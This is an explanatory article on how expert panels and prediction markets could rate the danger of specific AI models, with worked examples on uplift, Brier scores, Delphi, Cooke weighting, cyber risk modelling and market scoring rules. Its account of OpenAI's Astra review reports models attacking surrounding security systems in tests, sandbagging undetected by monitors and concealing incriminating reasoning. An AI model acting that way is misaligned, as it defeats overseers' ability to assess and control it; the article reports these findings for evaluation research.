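# Markets versus expert panels for rating the danger of individual AI models

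## What does it mean to rate the danger of one AI model?

A danger rating is a judgement of how much harm one artificial intelligence (AI) model, released in a particular way, is likely to cause. The companies that build the most capable models make these judgements before major releases and focus mostly on very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to judge its own models, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Such events are too rare for anyone to rate a model by counting past cases, so a rating is a forecast.

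The forecast can come from a committee of experts or from the price at which people bet on harm or insure against it. Comparing the two requires first defining what the forecast is about.

### The model and its deployment

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a developer produces by training. A deployment is the arrangement for using the model, including who gets access, through which product, with what tools, and with what filters on requests and answers. Much of the danger depends on the deployment, so the same model can be safe with a few hundred vetted testers and dangerous as a free download. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can block requests, close suspicious accounts and withdraw the model altogether. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, train the model to stop refusing harmful requests and run it without filters, and nobody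 can recall the copies.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, shows how much a model's dangerous capabilities can differ from the danger it poses as released. Two days earlier, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had rated the model Critical, the highest level in its scheme, for its ability to attack computer systems. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and chained them into a working attack on the underlying machine. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra fit for release. The Critical rating describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, whereas the release decision concerned the model with refusals, filters and monitoring in place, and with advanced security work open at first only to a small group of testers. Astra therefore has at least two deployments, and a single figure for "the danger of Astra" would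 not fit either of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The tests covered the main model without the safeguards used in production, so a rater who took the results as the failure rate of the whole product would overstate the danger.

OpenAI's framework reflects this dependence on deployment. OpenAI must reassess a model when it enables fine-tuning (further training by customers) or releases the model's weights, if the old assessment no longer reasonably applies. If it plans to release the weights, its testers should fine-tune the model as an attacker would. A rating can also go out of date without any change to the model, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI therefore treats any one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

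### Uplift

Some people would do harm without the model. Uplift is the extra harm that becomes possible because people have it, and measuring uplift means comparing two worlds:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{release}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no release})$$

Suppose the chance of a major attack on a power grid next year is 3% if a developer holds its model back and 4% if it releases the model. The uplift is the difference, one percentage point. A rater who reports 4% attributes to the model three points of risk that would exist without it. A rater who reports only that the model can write malicious code has not compared release with non-release, since other tools can write such code too. Nobody can observe uplift directly, even afterwards, because the developer either releases the model or doesn't.

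The answer depends heavily on what the world without the model contains. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has equivalent rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For the most advanced weapons work, the policy gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A new model can show large uplift over a fixed baseline like these even if ten rivals already offer the same help. But almost every model looks harmless if the baseline moves to include whatever else is on the market today. Ten successive releases that each add half a point of yearly risk would together add five points, even though no single release looks alarming.

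Both companies leave some room for the moving comparison, which they call marginal risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer has released an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. It must then announce the change, stay more protective than that developer and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Anthropic commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk even where its own marginal contribution is small, and its board and oversight trust must approve any decision in which the marginal argument plays a major role. These conditions address a reasonable worry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study of twelve companies' rules, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards sink across the industry. Two raters who agree about a model can also rate its uplift differently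 because they chose different baselines.

### Levels, probabilities and arguments

A rating can be a level. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before deployment. A model has Critical capability if it poses a meaningful risk of opening a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and safeguards must then cover development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new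 kinds of attack given only the goal.

These definitions date from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way, but OpenAI still used the 2025 wording when it rated Astra in September.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) now grade the safeguards on a model rather than the model's danger, but they are easy to misread because the term has changed meaning. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of the company's policy, from 2023, ASLs described both models and the safeguards they needed, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. From October 2024 the term covered only safeguards, and since a rewrite in February 2026 Anthropic has used it only for the protections it maintains on existing models.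 The version in force in late 2026 is 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2. "ASL-3" now refers to a package of filters, access controls, attack testing and security measures.

For the models themselves, Anthropic now asks whether they have crossed any of four thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage
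- the ability to stand in for the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of that kind
- enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that the AI could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe
- the ability to automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in sensitive fields, including AI itself

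Levels are convenient because each comes with instructions, but they are coarse. A model just short of High gets the same label as one far below it, and no one could show that a "High" rating was wrong by counting later events.

A rating can instead be the probability of a stated harm by a stated date. An invented example is "There is a 2% chance that, within twelve months of release through a paid service with filters, criminals use model X in an attack that costs more than $1 billion." This specifies the model, deployment, harm and deadline, so an observer can check a year later whether the harm occurred, though "use" would need a tighter definition before anyone bet money on it. To express uplift, the rating also needs a probability for the scenario in which the model is not released. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy requires such a number.

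The remaining form is what engineers in aviation and nuclear power call a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. For AI, Stelling and colleagues list three usual lines of argument: the model lacks the dangerous ability, outside controls would stop the harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a long example. Its section on models acting against their developers' intentions rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the list of threats is sufficient. An overall assessment of risk follows.

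Critics can challenge specific claims in an argument laid out like this, but turning the argument into a number is harder. If a conclusion needed eight independent claims and each had a 90% chance of being true, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. Some of Anthropic's claims serve as backups for others, so that calculation doesn't apply directly, and readers can't do the correct one from phrases like "somewhat unlikely". The method is also not yet mature. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

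### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

High, Critical and Anthropic's four thresholds are mostly capability thresholds: levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm, such as a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people.

Some invented numbers show how capability and risk can differ. Suppose 200 groups a year would try to mount a serious attack with a model's help, and one in fifty would succeed if nothing stopped them. With filters that block 99% of the groups, the expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.04 a year. With filters that block 90%, it is 0.4. With open weights and no filters, it is 4. The model's capability is the same in all three cases, but the risk varies by a factor of 100. Testers can measure capability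 by testing the model in a laboratory, but they can't measure the number of attackers or how well the filters hold that way, and the risk depends on both.

That is probably why developers lean on capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should instead start by stating the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then use that figure to set pairs of thresholds, so that if a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of safeguards must reach another or the company pauses. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition behind them. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, but the criticism still largely applies. Anthropic's current recommendations depend on whether attackers become "significantly more likely"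 to cause catastrophe, and OpenAI's on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk.

Capability thresholds can also be hard to apply. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research is for AI progress to double its pace, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms), a year at double pace would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November the company told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived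 from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a company's direction and the other is about a single model. Only the statement in the system card is a danger rating in the sense used here.

### Scoring a forecaster

Each model release has only one outcome, so if a rater gives a disaster a 10% chance and none happens, we learn almost nothing about the rater's skill. Accuracy can be judged only over many forecasts, and researchers measure it in several ways.

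Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A rater who gives 10% to each of fifty events is well calibrated if about five happen. If fifteen happen, the rater has badly understated the danger. Calibration alone is not enough, because a rater who assigns every model the average rate of harm will be well calibrated but will not help distinguish one model from another.

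The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Take five imaginary releases and a forecast, for each, of whether a defined harm will follow within a year:

| Model | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
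| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 0.94, which gives a Brier score of 0.188. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random harmful release above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has six pairs of a harmful and a harmless release. The forecaster ranks five of them correctly but places B above C, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every forecast would leave the AUC at 0.83, because the order would not change, but would worsen the Brier score to 0.237. AUC is the relevant measure for deciding which models to examine first, but checking a risk threshold requires accurate probabilities.

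The Brier score, where lower is better, works poorly for rare events. If one release in a thousand causes a disaster, a rater who always says 0% scores 0.001000, and one who always gives the true rate of 0.1% scores 0.000999. A rater who always says 2%, twenty times too high, does worse than the one who denied any danger. Scores on everyday questions are therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes.

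### Panels and markets

An expert panel is a chosen group of people whose judgements are combined into one rating, by discussion, by formula or both. Its rating can take any of the three forms. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 4 cents, observers read the price as a probability of about 4%. A market needs an event that someone can later confirm or rule out, so it can yield a probability but not a safety argument.

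Panels and markets should both be judged on accuracy, and the scores above apply equally to a panel's numbers and a market's prices. They should also be judged on how easily an interested party can push a rating up or down, since developers, rivals and investors all gain or lose by it.

The speed of a rating also matters. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It settled on the Critical rating 25 days later and released the model two days after that. Any outside panel or market would have had less than a month to be useful before the release.

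It would also have needed facts that were not public, because the results that raised the alarm came from OpenAI's internal tests. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees and publishes them with some passages removed. A panel can read such material under a promise of secrecy. Traders outside the company can't, and a trader inside it has an unfair advantage over other traders.

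Finally, a rating has to help someone decide what to do. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must have particular safeguards in place. A market price of 4 cents doesn't require any action until a developer or regulator has decided how high a probability is too high for a given deployment.

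## How does an expert panel arrive at a rating?

The people who rate individual models today mostly work for the companies that built them. At OpenAI, the panel is the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are senior staff from different parts of the company. The group recommends which safeguards a model needs before deployment. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a safety committee of the board oversees the decision.

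Outsiders supply evidence and criticism, but OpenAI itself gave GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, introduces a pilot in which four outside organizations examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure site inside the company. They are METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and deception, and Transluce and Goodfire, which build tools for studying what happens inside a model. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute run their own tests, and the European Union has a scientific panel that can alert its regulators to a dangerous model.

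### From test results to a verdict

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets Californian and European law, describes how it gets from tests to a rating. Staff first decide which scores on automated tests would suggest that a model has reached a new tier, then run the tests. The scores are only a proxy for real danger. A low score can help rule the tier out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. Staff therefore add evidence that takes longer to gather, such as attacks by human experts, consultations and costly outside tests. The final decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it sometimes treats the model as if it had.

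Astra followed this route in the summer of 2026. Early results left OpenAI unable to rule out Critical capability, and the automated tests soon stopped being informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data had included some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In the expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user account.

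None of these results determines the rating by itself. The relevant part of the definition of Critical requires success against many critical systems, and OpenAI judged that a browser and an operating system were enough.

Before release, OpenAI also had to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. In a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated network where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Other evidence was unfavourable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could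 do so undetected by the company's monitors, which is a problem for any rating that depends on test scores. OpenAI weighed all this and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. Its announcements of the verdict give no probability, vote or range of opinion, so an outsider cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed easily or were split.

OpenAI's current procedure, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), takes a model through research in isolation, use by staff, and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review before staff use includes testing whether the model evades restrictions and replaying past coding sessions to see how it would behave in them. Before public release, OpenAI runs further attack tests, brings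 in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the warnings its monitors raised during staff use. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at any stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or hold the model back.

### Delphi and IDEA

A committee that reaches an overall judgement through discussion may defer to its most senior or most confident member. Structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical estimates, is meant to limit this. The oldest widely used version is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s.

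In a Delphi study, each expert receives the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates a summary of the numbers and the arguments, including those behind unusually high or low answers, without naming anyone. The experts revise their estimates, again in private, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and reduces the influence of rank.

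Three rounds of Delphi typically take three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release would not have been enough for a full study.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a shorter variant. The experts study the question and make private estimates. They then discuss the results, where they may find that they have read the question differently or that one of them knows something the others don't. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organizers combine the second estimates.

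Experts using IDEA also give each estimate in four parts, to reduce overconfidence: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. Suppose one expert gives a range of 0.5% to 4% for the chance of a stated harm, with a best guess of 1% and 60% confidence in the range. Another expert may have given a range with 90% confidence, so the two ranges are not directly comparable. Organizers can stretch or shrink them to a common confidence level. To convert the first expert's range to 80% confidence, they can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of roughly 0.3% to 5%.

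### Cooke's classical model

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a way to test whether some panel members are better estimators than others, which neither Delphi nor IDEA does in its basic form. Statisticians call his method the classical model. Before the real questions, the experts answer test questions from their own field to which the organizers know the answers. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a low value that the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

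Those three values mark out four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares $p_i$ and the shares actually observed over $N$ test questions $s_i$. The expert's calibration score is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \;>\; 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

The sum measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones, and $\chi^2_3$ is a standard statistical distribution for judging such differences. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. On twenty test questions, about two true answers should fall outside a calibrated expert's 90% ranges. If four fall outside, two above and two below, and the other sixteen are split evenly around the expert's medians, the score is 0.62. If eight fall outside in the same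 balanced way, the score is 0.006.

An expert could earn a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which rewards narrow ranges:

$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_{ij}}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the share of a common background range that the expert's bin $i$ takes up on question $j$. This range is wide enough to hold every expert's answers, and an expert who puts 90% of the probability in a small part of it scores highly. An expert's weight is proportional to $C \times K$ if $C$ reaches a cut-off, often 0.05, and is zero otherwise. The expert with eight misses would therefore get no weight, however precise the answers looked.

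Test questions are hard to find for AI danger because there is no stock of past AI catastrophes to draw on. Organizers would have to use related facts, such as how often last year's models completed a certain kind of attack. An expert might know these well and still misjudge the chance of a first catastrophe. Weighting the experts may also make little difference. Lorenz and Fritz reanalysed a 2019 study of melting ice sheets that used Cooke's method, and found that the weighted and unweighted medians for 2050 under strong warming were close.

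### Five experts and a 2% limit

Once the experts have answered, a formula must turn their numbers into one rating. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that releasing a model will lead to a specific disaster within a year, and the developer has promised not to release the model if the rating is above 2%. The experts answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%.

| Formula | Panel's rating | Release allowed? |
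| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 1% | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.3% | No |

The median is the middle answer. For the geometric mean of odds, the organizers convert each probability $q$ into odds, $q/(1-q)$, multiply the five results together and take the fifth root:

$$\left(0.00100 \times 0.00503 \times 0.0101 \times 0.0526 \times 0.25\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.0146$$

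Odds of 0.0146 correspond to a probability of about 1.4%. The ordinary average (the arithmetic mean) is 5.3%, and four of those percentage points come from the expert who said 20%.

One pessimist can pull up the arithmetic mean, and one very confident optimist can pull down the geometric mean of the odds. If the most worried expert says 40% instead of 20%, the arithmetic mean jumps to 9.3%, the geometric mean rises only to 1.7%, and the median doesn't change. If the least worried expert says 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean hardly changes but the geometric mean falls to 0.6%. Cooke's weights could produce a low or a high rating. If only the experts who said 0.5% and 5% passed the test, with weights of 80% and 20%, the rating would be 1.4%. With the weights reversed, it would be 4.1%.

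The right formula depends on why the experts disagree. The arithmetic mean makes sense if the experts have different but equally likely theories of how the disaster could happen, since a one-in-five chance of a 20% risk is already a 4% risk. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are reading the same evidence with some random error. The median protects against a single wild answer, but it would still be 1% if the two most worried experts both said 90%. For a disaster that a developer badly wants to avoid, there is a good case for the arithmetic mean, because the other two can hide a serious minority warning. The organizers need to choose the formula before they see the numbers, so that they can't pick the one that gives the rating they want.

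### A six-step model of cyber risk

A panel can also estimate the parts of a danger and leave the total to arithmetic. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed such a method at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and applied it to cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Standard categories yield 560 combinations, so the team keeps only the most plausible and important.
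2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each necessary step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers do not use AI, from past incidents and expert advice.
4. Choose measurable signs of what an AI model can do, in practice its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
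5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation to get a range of possible yearly damage.

The parts multiply, as an invented example shows. Without AI, 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, and an attack has three steps with success rates of 50%, 40% and 10%. That gives 1,000 attempts with a 2% chance of success, or 20 successful attacks. At $500,000 each, they cause $10 million of damage a year. Suppose a new model brings in 10 more groups, raises attempts to 30 per group, and lifts the three success rates to 60%, 50% and 15%. Yearly damage about quadruples to $40.5 million, even though no input rises by more than half. The uplift is the increase of $30.5 million a year.

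Errors multiply in the same way, so the estimates need checking. For the third step, the team sent twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert for review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and only past rates, which are easier to judge than the effects of a new model.

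In the fifth step, organizers show experts a benchmark task and ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if this were the hardest task its AI model could reliably solve. "Reliably" means more than nine times in ten. The experts follow the IDEA protocol and answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Forecasters with strong track records question their reasoning during the discussion. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

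In the final step, the simulation picks an expert at random with equal probability, draws values for the whole scenario from that expert's answers, and computes the damage. It repeats this many times and averages the results. This gives the arithmetic average of the damage that each expert's answers imply, so one very worried expert can raise it a good deal.

A finished model of this kind could speed up ratings, because experts would do their work once and the model would then convert each new AI model's benchmark scores directly into an estimate of damage. But the method requires benchmarks on which the best AI models still score well below the maximum. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench would have shown only that its ability was beyond what the benchmark could measure, and experts would have had to start again with harder tasks.

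The example question also assumes that criminals have full access to the AI model, so a danger rating would need a separate estimate of the effect of a real deployment's filters and access rules. The simulation captures the experts' uncertainty about average damage better than it captures the rare attacks that developers' thresholds for severe harm address. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it probably understates the total when a few such attacks do most of the harm, and they recommend modelling them separately.

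### Many narrow questions or one broad one?

A simpler approach is to show experts everything known about a model and ask how much damage its release would cause. It is disputed whether splitting the question into parts improves the answer.

Narrow questions are easier to think about. A malware specialist may have a well-founded view on whether an AI model would help someone write a particular program, but no special insight into next year's total losses from crime. Splitting an estimate into parts also shows where the danger comes from. If nearly all of the model's help comes at one step of an attack, defenders know where to spend their money, and testers know which ability to measure more carefully. Critics can also challenge a single number without rejecting the whole rating.

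The main argument against splitting the question up is that someone must design the model that combines the answers, and that model may leave out something that matters more than any single answer. The invented example treated the number of attackers and their success rate as separate inputs. In reality, a higher success rate makes crime more profitable and attracts more criminals. Defenders also spend more on security when losses grow. Murray and colleagues do not model the link between success and the number of attackers, although they recognize that it probably exists. An expert who answers one broad question can allow, at least roughly, for such reactions, and can also allow for routes to harm that nobody listed.

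Agreement on narrow questions can also be misleading. Five experts might give similar answers for every step of an attack, yet their estimates of the yearly damage might differ tenfold because they disagree about how criminals and defenders would react. If the organizers publish only the computed total, readers can't see that disagreement. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer the same narrow question, so the combined numbers may not describe an attack that any of them had in mind.

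There are still too few incidents that clearly trace back to AI to show whether experts predict losses better by answering narrow questions about each step or one broad question about the total damage. A sensible panel would ask both, since the narrow questions take weeks and the broad one adds little work. If the steps imply damage of $40 million and the same experts directly estimate $400 million, the organizers should look for the missing factor before they publish either figure.

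### Panels of language models

Because human panels are slow and expensive, Lorenz and Fritz tried replacing the experts with language models. Their software gives several copies of a model the same evidence but different roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. Each copy writes an estimate with reasons. Another copy acts as facilitator and circulates an anonymous summary. The panel revises its estimates in response, as in a human Delphi study.

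The researchers tested the method on questions with known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks on which many AI agents had published success rates, hid one result at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the rest. Estimates from panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. The estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results.

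These are good results for a limited task. The panels gave only one round of answers, so the correlations do not show that the Delphi discussion helped. On one benchmark, BountyBench, much of the correlation came from knowing that some types of task are easier than others, and within a single type it was only 0.71. The panels also depended heavily on knowing which AI agent they were judging. Without the names of agents and benchmarks, the correlations within task types fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and below zero on the other two. An unreleased model has no public reputation for a panel to draw on, and it may be stronger than any earlier model. On the benchmark CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see.

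An AI agent's success rate on laboratory tasks differs from the probability that criminals will cause harm with it. For questions closer to real harm, there was no true answer to check against, so Lorenz and Fritz compared the software with people. An earlier study by Murray's team had asked two groups of human experts how likely attackers would be to succeed in developing malware with AI models of increasing ability. The two groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, so the rating depended heavily on which experts were asked. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5 points of the more worried group and Opus 4.1's within 13. This makes the software a plausible stand-in for a human panel, but the human panels may be wrong.

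Agreement among copies of one language model is also weak evidence that they are right. In a test on ransomware questions, discussion reduced the average gap between copies of the same model playing different roles from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, but the gap between different models playing the same role fell only from 4.8 to 4.4. Five copies that agree may share the same errors, so comparing panels that run on different models gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

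The software was more clearly useful for finding badly worded questions. One question in the ransomware study was how large a ransom would be, and the briefing included both the share of victims who pay (30%) and the typical payment ($550,000). Most of the artificial experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, but the question was meant to cover only victims who pay. Their written reasoning revealed the mistake. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. An organizer could test questions this way before paying human experts to answer them.

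## How does a prediction market arrive at a rating?

Traders in a prediction market combine their estimates by buying and selling event contracts, which usually pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The organizers of an expert panel instead have to pick a formula that turns several estimates into one.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if model X causes a certain harm costs 4 cents. A trader who thinks the harm has a 10% chance expects to get back 10 cents for every 4 cents spent, so she buys. Someone who puts the chance at 1% sells. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until neither side wants to trade more, which is why observers read the price as a probability. Nobody decides in advance how much each opinion counts. Traders who stake more money move the price further, which helps accuracy if the people who bet the most also know the most. People who keep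 betting badly run out of money, but only after many bets.

### When a price is not a probability

Some traders buy a contract for reasons other than believing it is underpriced. A hospital chain that would lose heavily in a large cyberattack might pay 8 cents for a contract with a 4% chance of paying $1, because the money would arrive when the hospitals needed it. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) point out in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* that this kind of hedging by cautious traders can bias a price, and that small investors who herd into a contract can push its price away from its real value.

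Prices can also be wrong when a contract takes years to pay out. Suppose everyone agrees that a harm has a 10% chance of happening within five years, the exchange pays no interest, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A Yes contract, which pays $1 if the harm happens, is then worth 8.2 cents today, so nobody will pay more than that for it. A No contract has a 90% chance of paying $1 and is worth 74 cents today. It costs more than that whenever Yes is below 26 cents, so nobody will buy it then. At the outset, a Yes price of 25 cents could therefore go uncorrected even though every trader believes the chance is 10%. The possible error shrinks as the deadline approaches.

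The price also depends on the resolution, the decision on whether the event happened. Strictly, the price is an estimate of the chance that the person who resolves the contract will say Yes. If a harm has a 10% chance of happening, but traders expect that person to blame model X for it only half the time, the contract is worth 5 cents.

### Order books and automated market makers

The Information describes Kalshi and Polymarket as the two biggest prediction markets. Both match traders through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Suppose the best offer to buy the contract on model X is at 3 cents, and the offers to sell are for 100 contracts at 6 cents and 200 at 10 cents. The price is between 3 and 6 cents, and most websites would show the midpoint or the last trade. A trader who buys 300 contracts pays $26 and leaves 10 cents as the latest price, which makes the harm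 look about twice as likely because the market is so thin.

If nobody has posted an offer, there is no price. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, solved this by designing a program that always offers to trade. His *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) describes a rule that works as an automated market maker when there are many traders and as a scoring rule, a formula that pays individuals for accurate forecasts, when there are few. Even a single trader can therefore produce a usable estimate.

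The most widely used market scoring rule is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Hanson (2007) explains in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that it is the only one under which a bet on one event given another leaves the probability of the given event unchanged. This suits questions about releasing a model, because a bet on harm if a developer releases a model would not change the market's estimate of whether the developer will release it.

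The program keeps a tally of the Yes contracts ($q_Y$) and No contracts ($q_N$) it has sold, and computes a cost function:

$$C(q_Y, q_N) = b \ln\left(e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}\right)$$

A trader pays the difference between $C$ after the trade and $C$ before it. The price of one more small piece of a Yes contract is

$$p_Y = \frac{e^{q_Y/b}}{e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}}$$

The Yes and No prices always add up to $1. The operator chooses $b$, which sets how much money it takes to move the price.

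Suppose a market on model X has $b = 100$, in dollars. The operator thinks 10% is a sensible opening price, so it starts the tally as if it had already sold 219.7 No contracts, which makes $C$ $230.26. A trader who believes the chance is 20% buys 81.09 Yes contracts, which raises the price to 20 cents and $C$ to $242.04. She pays the $11.78 difference, or about 14.5 cents per contract. If the harm happens, she collects $81.09, for a profit of $69.31.

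She could have bought fewer contracts or more. The table shows what she would expect to earn, given her belief of 20%, by pushing the price to different levels:

| New price | She pays | Profit if the harm happens | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | $5.72 | $40.55 | $3.54 |
| 20% | $11.78 | $69.31 | $4.44 |
| 30% | $25.13 | $109.86 | $1.87 |
| 40% | $40.55 | $138.63 | −$4.71 |

She does best by stopping at her own estimate, which is the main reason for reading an LMSR price as a probability. This assumes she has enough money and does not mind risk. With only $5 to spend, she could push the price no higher than 14.4%, and observers would underestimate how worried she was.

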